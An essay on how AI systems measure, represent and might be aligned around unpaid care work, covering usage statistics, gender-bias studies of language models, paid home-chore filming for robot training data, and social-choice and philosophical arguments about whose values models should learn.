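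Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, while the average value of a task fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. In its summary, Anthropic attributes the fall to more personal questions about sport, product comparisons and home maintenance, and it later mentions sports results, the weather and the move of coding work to another service. By this measure, the average value of Claude's work can fall just because more people use it to run their homes. Anthropic discloses the calculation and calls the effect mechanical, but a reader who sees only the falling average could easily conclude that the new users get less out of Claude.

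Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) contains much more about life at home. Personal use rises from around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical information. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. Requests for advice on sleep peak at about 5 a.m., and some may come from parents of babies, though Anthropic does not identify who asks.

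The June report also changed how it measures value, comparing computing costs with wages only for work-related conversations. This avoids assigning a worker's wage to personal conversations, such as a family's questions, but it leaves well over a third of conversations out of the analysis.

Neither report has a category for unpaid care. Since January 2026, Anthropic has divided conversations into work, coursework and personal use. A daughter who appeals against a decision on her father's care is doing something a social worker might be paid to do, but her conversation would probably count as personal, as would one about fan fiction or a workout plan. In Anthropic's report, guidance makes up 11 percent of conversations, and more than 80 percent of these are personal. So roughly one conversation in eleven gives someone personal guidance, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of those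 people are carers.

Anthropic could report how many conversations help someone look after another person, just as it now reports how many help someone write marketing copy. It would need few new tools, because it already uses a model to sort conversations into more than 30 kinds of output while keeping individual ones private. Alongside O*NET, it could use the UN's classification of activities for time-use surveys, which has separate headings for unpaid housework and unpaid care.

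Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their use of the product. Only 12 percent of the respondents were women, and the survey asked mainly about paid work. Even with new questions, surveying this group could reveal little about women, who do most of the world's care work.

### Gender roles in stories, images and quarrels

*Challenging Systematic Prejudices*, a 2024 UNESCO study of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, found that one of the models gave women domestic roles four times as often as men. It also found that models associated women's names with words such as "home", "family" and "children", and men's with "business", "salary" and "career".

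Whether such a result counts as a stereotype depends on what it is compared with. Women do 2.5 times as many hours of unpaid care as men, so a model that divided housework evenly in every story would misrepresent how households divide it. A ratio of four to one counts characters' roles rather than hours, so it isn't directly comparable with that figure and may not be the exaggeration it appears to be. Even an accurate ratio can do harm in a conversation if the model treats an average as a fact about one family, for example by replying about "her" when a user writes "my partner stays at home with the baby".

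In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) studied power between characters in 500,000 stories from five models, set in three areas of American life: learning, labour and love. Some prompts gave both characters equal standing, while others made one depend on the other, as when a star student helps a struggling one. Characters whose names suggested a racial minority background were far more likely to be the ones in need. The study is strong evidence that models assign dependence unequally, but less direct evidence about care, because a tutor or a colleague who helps is seldom doing unpaid care work.

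Research on images has also concentrated on paid jobs. In 2023 Bloomberg used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce hundreds of pictures for each of 14 occupations. Men dominated most of the occupations, but most of the housekeepers were women. Bloomberg did not request pictures of people looking after their own parents, so the test can't show whether the generator would have drawn mostly women or men.

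A study of couples' quarrels comes closer to housework at home. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) described disagreements between two named partners and had models take a side. The researchers changed the names while keeping the dispute the same, and calculated a score for each topic. A score of 0 means that the model favoured neither partner, and a higher one means that it leaned towards the partner with a woman's name. Two small open models gave these results for couples with one woman's name and one man's:

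| Topic of the quarrel | Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Cooking | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Chores | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Money | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Friends | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Both models leaned towards the woman on every topic, but much more strongly in quarrels about friends than in those about childcare. Other models in the study differed widely. Overall scores for general household disputes range from almost 0 to 1.14.

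A model that sides with women in household disputes because it associates the home with women still reflects a stereotype. A wife whose husband won't wash up might welcome this bias, but it would work against a man who does most of the caring and wants his partner to do more. The models are also old and small, and taking sides in a quarrel is an artificial task. A current assistant would be more likely to suggest that the couple talk.

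### Summaries of 617 people's care records

The best-known recent study of care concerns the people who receive it. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested how AI models summarise case notes, a task social workers in England now use AI for. For a paper published in 2025, he took real notes on 617 older people from one English local authority, made a copy of each record with only the person's gender changed, and had several models summarise both versions. Any consistent difference within the resulting 29,616 pairs of summaries had to come from the change of gender.

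Google's Gemma described men's needs in more serious terms than women's, using words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often in its summaries about men. In one pair of summaries, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman with the same record as independent and able to manage her personal care despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so training on human writing does not inevitably produce this bias.

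This experiment is unusually clean because it used real records and changed only one thing. It did not track the care decisions made from the summaries, so it can't show that any woman received less help. Google has since released newer versions of Gemma than the one tested. But English authorities allocate care according to need, and a social worker who reads only the summary could easily underestimate what a woman needs. Her relatives would then probably have to provide more unpaid care, although Rickman did not measure this.

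*Encoding Inequity* (2025) also studied the recipients of care. It analysed how language models describe the way a care robot should treat different people, and found systematic differences by age, disability, gender identity, sexuality and ethnicity. Because the carer was a robot, this study did not examine human carers either.

### Advice to unpaid carers

Published tests of the advice unpaid carers get from models are hard to find, even though people commonly ask Claude for personal guidance. Little research seems to have examined whether a daughter with a sick father would get different advice than her brother would.

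Rickman's method could test whether models advise daughters and sons differently about caring for a parent. A researcher could collect real letters from carers, with their permission, and make two copies of each that differ only in whether the writer is a daughter or a son. Each model would answer both versions many times. Readers who didn't know which version an answer was for would then record whether it recommended leaving work, sharing the care with siblings or paying for help. If a model advised 50 percent of sons and 60 percent of daughters to share the care, about 400 answers to each version would give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A company could run the test in an afternoon, but collecting the letters would take far longer.

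Such a test would detect stereotypes but not the undervaluing of care work, because a model might give sons and daughters the same advice and give care too little weight in both cases.

### Whether models undervalue care

People who say that AI undervalues care may mean that statistics assign care too little value. That is easy to show for GDPval, whose formula would value an hour of unpaid care at zero. But the formula reflects how a company measures work, and the company's models do not necessarily value work the same way. No one has shown that training a model on GDPval makes its output less favorable to mothers.

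They may also mean that the models treat care as less important than other things. There is hardly any direct evidence on this, and it is mixed. Christian and colleagues found that reward models based on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", especially high. Rickman found that a model from the same family played down women's need for care. The two results are compatible, since ranking warm words highly is different from conveying how serious a particular woman's needs are.

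A fair test of whether a model undervalues care would compare care with something else that costs as much. Suppose a model receives two letters from a woman who plans to cut her working week to three days for two years. Her salary is the same in both, but in one she wants to look after her father and in the other to study for a degree. If the model warns her about her pension in the first case and congratulates her in the second, it treats care as less valuable than study. The opposite result would also matter, because a model that praised her devotion and never mentioned the pension would be valuing the care at her expense.

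## Housework filmed to train robots

A language model can help a daughter challenge an insurer's decision about her father, but it can't do physical work such as washing his dishes. Companies that hope to sell robots for this work pay people to film themselves doing chores. The videos show housework in detail but very little of people caring for someone else.

### Chores on camera in Los Angeles

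The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) follows Salvador Arciga, who has delivered food and washed dishes at Disneyland. At a downtown café, a manager from Instawork gave him a headband that holds a phone and sent him home to do the dishes and clean his kitchen. Instawork, which usually finds temporary workers for stadiums, hotels and kitchens, hired more than 50 other people for the same work that day.

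The job paid $80 for two hours of footage. The Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet reports pay of $20 an hour. Both figures would be right if two hours of footage took four hours to make, but neither newspaper reports this. Some workers did complain that the work took longer than they expected because phone calls interrupted their recordings or reviewers rejected their videos.

Each task had to last between two and 15 minutes. Arciga described his actions aloud as he worked, in Spanish or English as he preferred: "Right now, I am going to use the spray."

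Sunain, a competitor with more than 1,400 contributors in Los Angeles, adds wrist cameras. Instawork assigns particular tasks, while Sunain encourages people to behave naturally, for example by pausing their cooking to turn off a running tap. Azzam and Samra Ahmed, a couple in Pasadena with daytime jobs, wear the cameras while they cook, play table tennis and watch Netflix.

### From a video to a robot's movements

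The web has much less video of hands at work than it has text. Developers have traditionally trained robots by having people operate them remotely, which requires expensive hardware. Simulations are cheaper but less effective for teaching robots to handle physical objects, such as picking up a glass. Yang (2026) explains in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that first-person video requires only a recording device and wages of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region.

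There is some evidence that such video helps. Yang cites a report from the chip designer Nvidia in which adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video improved robots' success rate by more than 50 percent on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and using a syringe. But robots still fail at folding T-shirts 20 to 30 percent of the time, according to Alexander Verl of the International Federation of Robotics. In a Beijing flat that Rest of World describes, a robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, and a human housekeeper did most of the chores. The roboticist Alan Fern called the bet on such data "very unproven".

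Companies first sort the videos. *Introducing Index*, by the robot maker Figure, describes how the company processes uploads to its recording app. Software removes poor footage, and analysts look for cheating. The company then discards any segment too similar to one it has already accepted, adjusts the mix of tasks to fit quotas, and adds written captions.

To teach a robot how to move, researchers need to know where the person's hands were as well as having the video. *EgoVerse* (2026) presents a dataset that combines video with 3D hand positions, camera movement and a description of the task for each recording. It contains 1,362 hours in about 80,000 episodes, averaging about a minute each. *Zeva-Ego* (2026), which uses the dataset for training, reports that it includes 2,087 people in 240 scenes.

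*EgoVLA* (2025) describes how researchers turned recordings like these into about 500,000 image-action pairs. A model trained on such pairs learns to predict from the image how the wrists and hands will move. Training corrects its predictions towards the recorded movement, much as pretraining corrects a language model's predictions towards the actual text.

A robot's hands differ from a person's, so the prediction still has to be adapted to the robot's body. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) lists several solutions, including converting human hand movements into movements of the robot's joints and training on human and robot recordings together. The EgoVerse team found that robots generally improve with more human data, but that the gain depends on how well the data fits what the robot is learning.

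Nobody knows how much footage a household robot would need. Arian Sadeghi of Micro1, a Californian company that collects such footage, told Yang "probably billions of hours". Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours a month. At 160,000 hours a month, collecting one billion would take about 520 years.

### Who owns the footage

Under an Instawork contractor agreement for a recording device called Data Hands, all recordings "belong exclusively to Instawork" and the worker may not keep a copy. Arciga used a phone in a headband, so his contract may have been different.

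MIT Technology Review's *The gig workers who are training humanoid robots at home* (2026) reports that Micro1 sells its workers' videos to robotics companies without telling the workers which companies. Some workers asked on the company's message channel whether it could delete their data, and Micro1 declined to comment on whether it does. Its chief executive, Ali Ansari, said people choose to take part and can stop at any time, but stopping does not bring back videos of their homes that Micro1 has already sold.

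### Other collections

Micro1, Figure and the German company MicroAGI run larger projects than Instawork's Los Angeles project. MicroAGI's platform Shift also sends cleaners and cooks into other people's homes. The Free Press' *I Lent My Apartment to an AI Company* describes how a reporter in Brooklyn received two hours of cleaning and a lunch for free from people with cameras on their hats. The figures for Shift's size and highest pay come from Inc. Russia's summary of a Business Insider investigation.

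| Collection | People taking part | Where they film | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instawork, Los Angeles | More than 50 hired in one day | Own homes | $80 for two hours of footage |
| Micro1, 71 countries | About 4,000, in different households | Own homes | $15 an hour for a student in Nigeria |
| Shift, 15 countries | More than 35,000 | Own homes, customers' homes and workplaces | Up to $30 an hour |
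| Figure's Index, 108 countries | More than 44,000 a week | Homes and businesses | $15 million in total |

The hourly rates make people's earnings look higher than they are. Shift has paid out about $10 million in 2026, which is less than $300 per person.

China has the most ambitious plan. Rest of World reports that the retailer JD.com is working with the city of Suqian to collect 10 million hours of footage in two years. Residents of a "data collection neighborhood" film their chores, and workers at a local care centre for old people wear head-mounted cameras. JD.com eventually wants 600,000 people to take part.

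The companies try to protect privacy mainly by hiding faces. Micro1 tells workers not to show their faces, and uses software and reviewers to remove any personal details that are recorded anyway. Shift blurs faces. But the footage still shows people's rooms, possessions and daily routines.

Workers also have to protect the privacy of people around them. MIT Technology Review spoke to Arjun, a tutor in Delhi who has to keep his two-year-old daughter out of the picture, and Sasha, a former banker in Nigeria who tries not to film her neighbours when she hangs out the washing. A two-year-old cannot consent to being recorded, and neither can some people in a care centre. Rest of World does not mention how the centre in Suqian handles consent.

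### What the recordings leave out

The videos are good at showing hand movements, objects and the order of steps. One app's instructions for taking out the rubbish, quoted in *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money*, are to remove the bag, tie it, put in a new liner and throw the rubbish out. Wrist cameras add details that a head camera can miss, such as exactly when a hand touches an object (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Ordinary video does not measure how hard the hand presses, and at least one company is developing gloves with sensors to measure this.

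Planning is mostly absent from the recordings, because somebody else has usually chosen the task. Arciga says in his narration that he is about to use the spray, but not why the stove needed cleaning before the floor. Sunain's unscripted recordings capture more planning, as the tap example shows. But a carer's planning often takes much longer. A daughter may notice over a week that her father has stopped finishing his meals, which a 15-minute clip can't show.

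The privacy rules also remove from the footage most of the attention that people pay to each other. When Arjun moves his daughter out of the frame, he is looking after a child, but Micro1 doesn't want that part of his day. The rule is right, since her privacy matters more than training a robot, but it leaves a dataset of homes in which nobody seems to need care. Sadeghi acknowledged the gap when he told Yang that "we haven't even gotten to human interactions".

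Responsibility is even harder to film. Carers spend much of their time being there in case something happens. A Workstream advertisement for a recording job near San Francisco offers $22 per hour of "usable footage" and excludes time spent sitting or standing idle. On video, a man sitting beside his sick father would look idle. Figure's removal of segments that resemble each other could also exclude some care. If a daughter makes her father's porridge the same way every morning because he likes it that way, footage of the second morning adds little to the dataset, although the repetition matters to him.

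The recordings also rarely show someone refusing care. A father may say he doesn't want a bath, and a good carer may put the towel away and try again after lunch. An app that requires a completed task would probably count this as a failure. Ansari says clumsy movements can teach a robot what not to do, but that is about how to do a task, not whether to stop when someone objects.

### Payment for housework or for video

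Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in China's Shandong province, films her chores six hours a day for 20 yuan ($3) an hour. "No one had paid me to cook and do laundry before," she told Rest of World. The pay could be seen as overdue recognition of work that women mostly do for free.

The companies pay for the video, not the housework. Gao cleans her flat again every day for the camera, so it is now spotless and she earns money for cleaning that it doesn't need. The Ahmeds once got nothing for cooking a meal because steam had blocked the picture, and they have avoided steamy dishes since. The data company Toloka bases payment on the amount of video uploaded, according to its *Get paid to record real-life tasks on your phone*. Gao likes the job partly because she can care for her teenage son while doing it, but nobody pays her for that care.

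A technology company may pay more for video of housework than a family pays a domestic worker to do it. The Sun Daily's *Indian workers training AI robots to do their jobs* (2026) describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai who earns 250 rupees for an hour of video. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked. Michigan Public (2026) reports on Meenakshi, an Indian domestic worker who gets 3,000 rupees a month from one household, which Sriramyachandra could earn with 12 hours of video. When Meenakshi asked for an annual bonus of 1,000 rupees, her employers fired her, then took her back a week later because nobody else would do the work for the same salary.

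The workers disagree about the job. Azzam Ahmed compared it to "getting paid for breathing", and he and his wife have each earned $1,200. A Nigerian medical student was drawn to the idea of helping train future robots, but finds it boring to iron his clothes for hours. Some of Arciga's friends tell him he is "the problem", because the robots may take people's jobs. He replies that new technology also creates jobs and that "people will still need people". Sriramyachandra thinks she might get a robot herself.

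The income may not last. Mark Graham, an Oxford professor who studies data work, told Business Insider that competition between suppliers lowers pay and weakens workers' bargaining power. Puneet Jindal, whose company collects footage in Indian factories, expects strong demand for three years but thinks better simulations or converted YouTube videos could then replace such footage.

### Whose home and whose way of caring

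These data mainly teach skills. A robot that learns from Arciga how to hold a spray bottle does not acquire his opinions, and most people would accept any safe grip. Values affect the training when developers choose among homes and habits that differ in more than technique.

Buyers choose which homes' footage to buy largely for commercial reasons. Ravi Rajalingam, who founded the data company Objectways, told Yang that some customers pay extra for footage from American homes because they expect Americans to buy robots first. He said kitchens and brooms in India are very different from American ones. A robot trained mainly on footage from American homes might be clumsy with an Indian broom at first. It might also learn to wash all the dishes together, which would be wrong in an observant Jewish home that keeps meat and dairy dishes apart.

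Somebody also has to decide when a room is clean. A robot that learned from Gao's repeated cleaning might aim for a standard that few families want, and a parent might prefer that it skip the floor and hang up the washing. Reviewers also have to judge safety. Aaron Prather, a roboticist at the standards organisation ASTM International, warned in MIT Technology Review that people's habits at home are not always safe. Ansari says Micro1 rejects videos that show unsafe methods, so the company decides which household risks are acceptable.

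Developers also decide how much each recording counts. The EgoVLA team used only a tenth of one 166-hour source, partly because its labels were less reliable and partly to keep it from dominating the training data. Figure's quotas have a similar effect. A company that sets a large quota for laundry and a small one for helping people eat is deciding what its robot will do well, regardless of what contributors film.

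The hardest choices will concern children and old people. The Chinese company GigaAI plans to test free household robots in Wuhan next year and will give priority to families with old people, children or pets, according to Asia News Network's *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*. Rajalingam's example of the danger is a robot that mistakes a baby for a doll and puts it in a bin. That would be a failure of skill that everyone would agree was wrong.

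People disagree more about ordinary help. Suppose one carer is filmed buttoning an old man's shirt for him in 20 seconds, and another is filmed waiting three minutes while he does it himself with stiff fingers. Both clips end with a buttoned shirt and could have the same caption. If the developer keeps the fast clip and discards the slow one as idle time, the robot learns to take over tasks that people can still manage. Some old people would be grateful for that, and others would resent it.

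MicroAGI's co-founder Bercan Kilic told The Free Press that "all we care about is diversity", and listed settings, lighting, objects, hands and gloves. A developer couldn't tell from any of these which clip shows better care. The man in the shirt could tell the developer, but none of these companies says it asks the people its workers look after.

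## What could entitle a group's values to be taught

People can claim a say in a model's values because they are responsible for the product, know more about the question or have to live with the result. Each of these reasons can justify a say on one question but not on another. A pharmacist knows the right dose of a medicine but has no special standing on whether someone should leave their job. Similarly, an old man in a clip of someone buttoning his shirt knows better than any reviewer whether he wanted the help. That gives him a strong claim to be asked about the clip, but it doesn't entitle him to decide how a robot should treat everyone else.

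In Coyne's terms, annotators' judgments can be evidence only about facts, whether about the world or about a community's opinions. On other questions, reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, so the developer has to choose between extension, which means following its own view, and authority, which means giving others the right to decide. A company's rights over its own product and the need to hold somebody responsible for harm support extension, while democratic legitimacy supports authority. What a daughter owes her father is probably one of these unsettled questions, unless moral facts answer it.

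### Developers

What an assistant tells people can affect the reputation of the company that sells it, and Coyne thinks the company may have a free-speech interest too. If the company hands decisions to annotators or a public panel and something goes wrong, it can excuse itself by saying it had good reason not to interfere, and then nobody might answer for the harm.

These points support control over an assistant's tone much better than control over its moral advice. If the advice about the father is bad, he and his children suffer most of the harm, and he may never have used the assistant. Coyne recognises that leaving such decisions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper from DeepMind, Gabriel (2020) likewise looks for a way to choose values without some people simply imposing theirs on others.

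Developers can reply that they can't avoid choosing, since even a public panel needs someone to recruit it, but they can set up a panel without controlling it. Governments create independent agencies to supervise government itself, and Coyne thinks companies could delegate authority in a similar way. A company can also be responsible for a decision that others are better able to judge, just as a hospital is responsible for its surgeons' work.

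Coyne's warning about "responsibility laundering" is aimed at companies that present their model's values as the judgment of experts or the public while continuing to overrule them. A company that keeps the final decision should say so and accept the blame.

### Experts and the Condorcet jury theorem

The case for experts is that some people are more likely to be right. A result named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet adds that a group of fairly reliable judges can be much better than any one of them. Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

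P(majority right) = sum over k from 6 to 11 of C(11,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11-k) = 0.753

Here C(11,k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of eleven. The majority is right about 75 percent of the time, and with 101 such judges it would be right about 98 percent of the time.

The result depends on independence. Suppose instead that none of the judges has ever cared for a relative, and that they share a blind spot as a result. Each is right 80 percent of the time on half the questions but only 40 percent of the time on the other half, which concern care. Every judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority does much worse:

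| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 51% |

On the questions about care, a majority of eleven is right only 25 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2 percent. Adding judges makes a group more reliable if its members are usually right, but almost certain to be wrong if they are usually wrong. A developer can't detect this from the level of agreement, because people who share a mistake also agree with each other. AI feedback has a similar weakness, because when one model gives all eleven judgments, any bias it has affects every one.

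Somebody also has to choose the experts. As with Delphi, that means deciding whose moral judgment is good, which Gabriel considers unavoidable for a machine that learns from moral experts.

The best reply is to choose experts whose mistakes are unlikely to coincide. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation can often see harms that outsiders miss. A panel on care might include a nurse, a pensions adviser, a man who gave up work to look after his wife, and someone who needs daily help. The panel is meant to notice as many kinds of harm as possible, so it wouldn't have to match the population. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, add that a developer might give less weight to annotators who influence one another, since their judgments aren't fully independent.

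### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

If there are moral facts, the daughter's question may have a right answer, and agreement among reliable, independent judges would be evidence for it. But Gabriel argues that finding the true moral theory would not settle what to teach a machine. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live, so a company that had found the true theory could not convince everyone by evidence and reasoning. It would still be imposing the theory on those who rejected it. Similarly, a doctor who knows the best treatment still needs the patient's consent.

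If there are no moral facts, nobody can be an expert on them. Experts could still predict what leaving work would do to the daughter's pension, or show her that two of her beliefs conflict. The developer would have to choose among people's attitudes, but it would not follow that the majority's should win, because "the majority should decide" is itself a moral view. So is the view that everyone should get the answer they want.

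Gabriel considers the dispute over whether moral facts exist less important than it looks, because developers can only teach a machine people's beliefs about value. Those beliefs help communities cooperate whether or not any fact makes them true. Gabriel is right that the training signal comes from people's beliefs, but whether moral facts exist still affects how a developer should treat disagreement. A lone dissenter might have noticed a moral fact that everyone else missed, if there are such facts, so counting votes could reject the correct view. If there are none, the dissenter's view is one more attitude for a fair procedure to take into account.

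Developers have reason to keep a model's values open to revision whether or not there are moral facts. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices and that people today may be making similar mistakes. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still expect people to later reject some of the views they hold now.

### The public

People who must live under a rule have a claim to help make it, even if they are not experts. Gabriel gives several arguments for voting: it treats people as equals, tends to leave more of them living under rules they have endorsed, and may produce better decisions. Voting can also give a rule legitimacy that a philosopher's proof would not, because people have actually accepted the rule rather than been shown that they ought to.

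A majority can still be unjust. If most people in a country thought that daughters rather than sons should nurse their parents, they could vote to teach that view to every assistant used there. Gabriel rejects the idea that whoever governs a territory automatically has the right to decide how AI behaves in it. So the public's claim needs limits, and he discusses two ways to find them.

Human rights are one possible basis for teaching a group's values. They have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, though for different reasons, and people can agree on a rule without agreeing on why. But the most widely accepted rights protect people from harm and offer little guidance on questions such as how to divide the care of a parent. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so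 it's unclear what they require of a chatbot.

The other is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by John Rawls in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the daughter, her brother or their father would be unlikely to choose a rule that daughters must always give up their jobs. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI to be safe. He is less sure that they would insist on human control or oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The weakness is that nobody has made this choice, so philosophers have to work out what people would choose, and they might reach different answers.

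### How the rule for combining views changes the result

Suppose 70 percent of the public would prefer to tell the daughter to keep her job and pay for help (answer A). The other 30 percent would tell her to leave it and care for her father herself (B). A third answer sets out what each course would cost her and him, and leaves the choice to her (C). Each group rates the answers out of 10:

| Answer | Worth to the majority | Worth to the minority | Average for the population | Worth to the group that likes it less |
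|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |

The average rating for A is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, the highest of the three, so a developer that wants the most satisfaction overall should teach A. A developer that wants to protect the worst-off group should teach C, which no group rates below 6. The majority would be a little less happy with C than with A, and the minority would be much happier.

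Each rule has obvious drawbacks. The average lets a large group's gain outweigh almost any loss to a small one. It also depends on who is recruited, because C would beat A if the majority's share fell below 62.5 percent. Under the rule that protects the worst-off, group size makes no difference, so C would still be chosen if the minority were a single person and everyone else gave up three points.

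Neither calculation is possible with ordinary preference data, because the data don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Developers could collect ratings, but one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's, and people can exaggerate. For example, if the minority rated A at 0 and C at 10, A would average 7.0 and C would win with 7.9.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example of how using the median, or middle rating, can prevent this. Two of three annotators give an answer a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3 but gives it a 0 to lower the average. The average falls from 5 to 4, but the median is 6 either way. But the median would not help the minority in the example above. The middle person in a 70/30 population belongs to the majority, so A would win with a median of 10.

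Social choice theory is the study of such rules. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, 23 voters rank three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Three well-known voting rules give three different winners:

- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20.
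- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is Z, and passes its votes to those voters' next choices. X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Most voters prefer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X, so the results go round in a circle. The rule drops the narrowest of these majorities, X's 12 to 11 over Y, and Y wins.

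No rule for combining preferences avoids the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out some modest requirements for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. The method must work for any set of individual rankings and produce a consistent order. If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking must put X above Y. The order of X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that a method can meet all these requirements only if one person's preferences always decide the result. Most practical rules give up the last requirement, so a third option can affect which of two others ranks higher.

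This matters for chatbots, whose answers are often near copies of one another. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a vote between a Chinese restaurant, which 52 percent prefer, and an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split 26 to 26 and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent. The Borda count, which standard RLHF implicitly uses, also handles near copies badly. An assistant's values could therefore depend on how many versions of each answer annotators saw.

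Conitzer and colleagues propose having several annotators rank the same answers and combining the rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. They don't say which rule is best, but outsiders can at least challenge a rule that a developer has stated.

### Users and pluralistic alignment

Unlike a law, an assistant doesn't require everyone to accept the same answer. Users can argue that the daughter is asking about her own life and should get help on her own terms. RLHF doesn't give her that, and Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, compares its answers to those a focus group would approve of most.

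Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to serve people with different values:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of philosophy.
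- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Answer C comes close to the Overton approach. A steerable model could give A to the majority, who value it at 10, and B to the minority, who value it at 9, for an average of 9.7. A distributional model would give A seven times in ten and B three times in ten, regardless of who asked. That would be worth 7.6 to the majority and 3.4 to the minority, an average of 6.3, which is less than if everyone got C. Matching a population's mix of answers makes sense for simulating a survey, but it's a poor way to advise one person.

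Steering is clearly the best option if satisfaction is the only test, and developers have some ways to do it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions personalised reward models, which can adapt to a user or group using very little information. But a model that infers the daughter's values from her religion or nationality may stereotype her, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories oversimplify people's views. Someone must also decide which perspectives to rule out, such as racist ones.

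Gabriel's deeper objection is that people's preferences are not always a good guide to what they should get. People want things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. People also adapt their preferences to hardship. A woman who has always heard that her time belongs to her family may ask only how to manage on less sleep. A model that does exactly what she asks helps her put up with an arrangement she might reject if she thought she had a choice.

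Users can reply that an assistant that overrules them for their own good is worse. Christian lists possible reasons to refuse what someone wants, including other people's preferences, the person's future wishes and their objective well-being. Parents rely on such reasons when they stop a child from poking metal into a socket. With adults, a developer needs much better evidence before assuming it knows best. An assistant can usually mention that the brother could help and then answer the woman's question. Refusal is easier to justify when the request would harm someone else.

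Presenting several answers is less intrusive but can create false balance if some have much less support than others. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to present multiple answers, whereas an earlier system merged the output of several models.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that lists of viewpoints leave out how roles, institutions and power shape people's values. The daughter answers to her father, her brother and her employer, who each expect something different of her. An assistant that knew only her religion and politics would miss most of what makes the decision hard.

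### Carers

Carers, paid or not, can claim to know from practice what it takes to look after someone who depends on them. The ethics of care, a tradition in moral philosophy, starts from this dependence. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into stages, each with its own virtue. A carer notices a need (attentiveness), accepts the job of meeting it (responsibility), does the work well (competence) and finds out how the other person received it (responsiveness). Someone who buttons an old man's shirt in 20 seconds may be competent but still fail at responsiveness if he wanted to do it himself.

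In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik explains why moral and political theory often overlooks this knowledge. She criticizes the idea of a social contract, in which independent people bargain for mutual benefit. A baby can't bargain, and a father who looks after one comes to count the baby's interests among his own instead of trading them against his. Gabriel's procedures also begin with people who are free and equal, so they could neglect those who can't take part. A defender of the veil of ignorance could answer that people behind it should allow for the possibility that they are helpless themselves.

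Gopnik also argues that carers have long dealt with a version of the alignment problem. They raise children who learn their values but can later change or reject them, and she thinks AI researchers could learn from how they do it. Her argument applies best to machines that set their own goals, which she considered far off when GPT-3 was still impressive. The argument is a reason to study how carers pass on values, but doesn't show that carers' own values are the right ones to teach.

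The main objection to the carers' claim is that a carer and the person cared for can want different things. A daughter may want her father in a care home so that she can sleep, and he may want to stay where he is. If developers let carers speak for everyone involved, they could silence the people who depend on that care. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children may need others to represent them, but many old and disabled people can speak for themselves. The carers' claim is therefore strongest on what the work involves, such as how interrupted sleep affects them, but the views of the person cared for should come first on how that person is treated.

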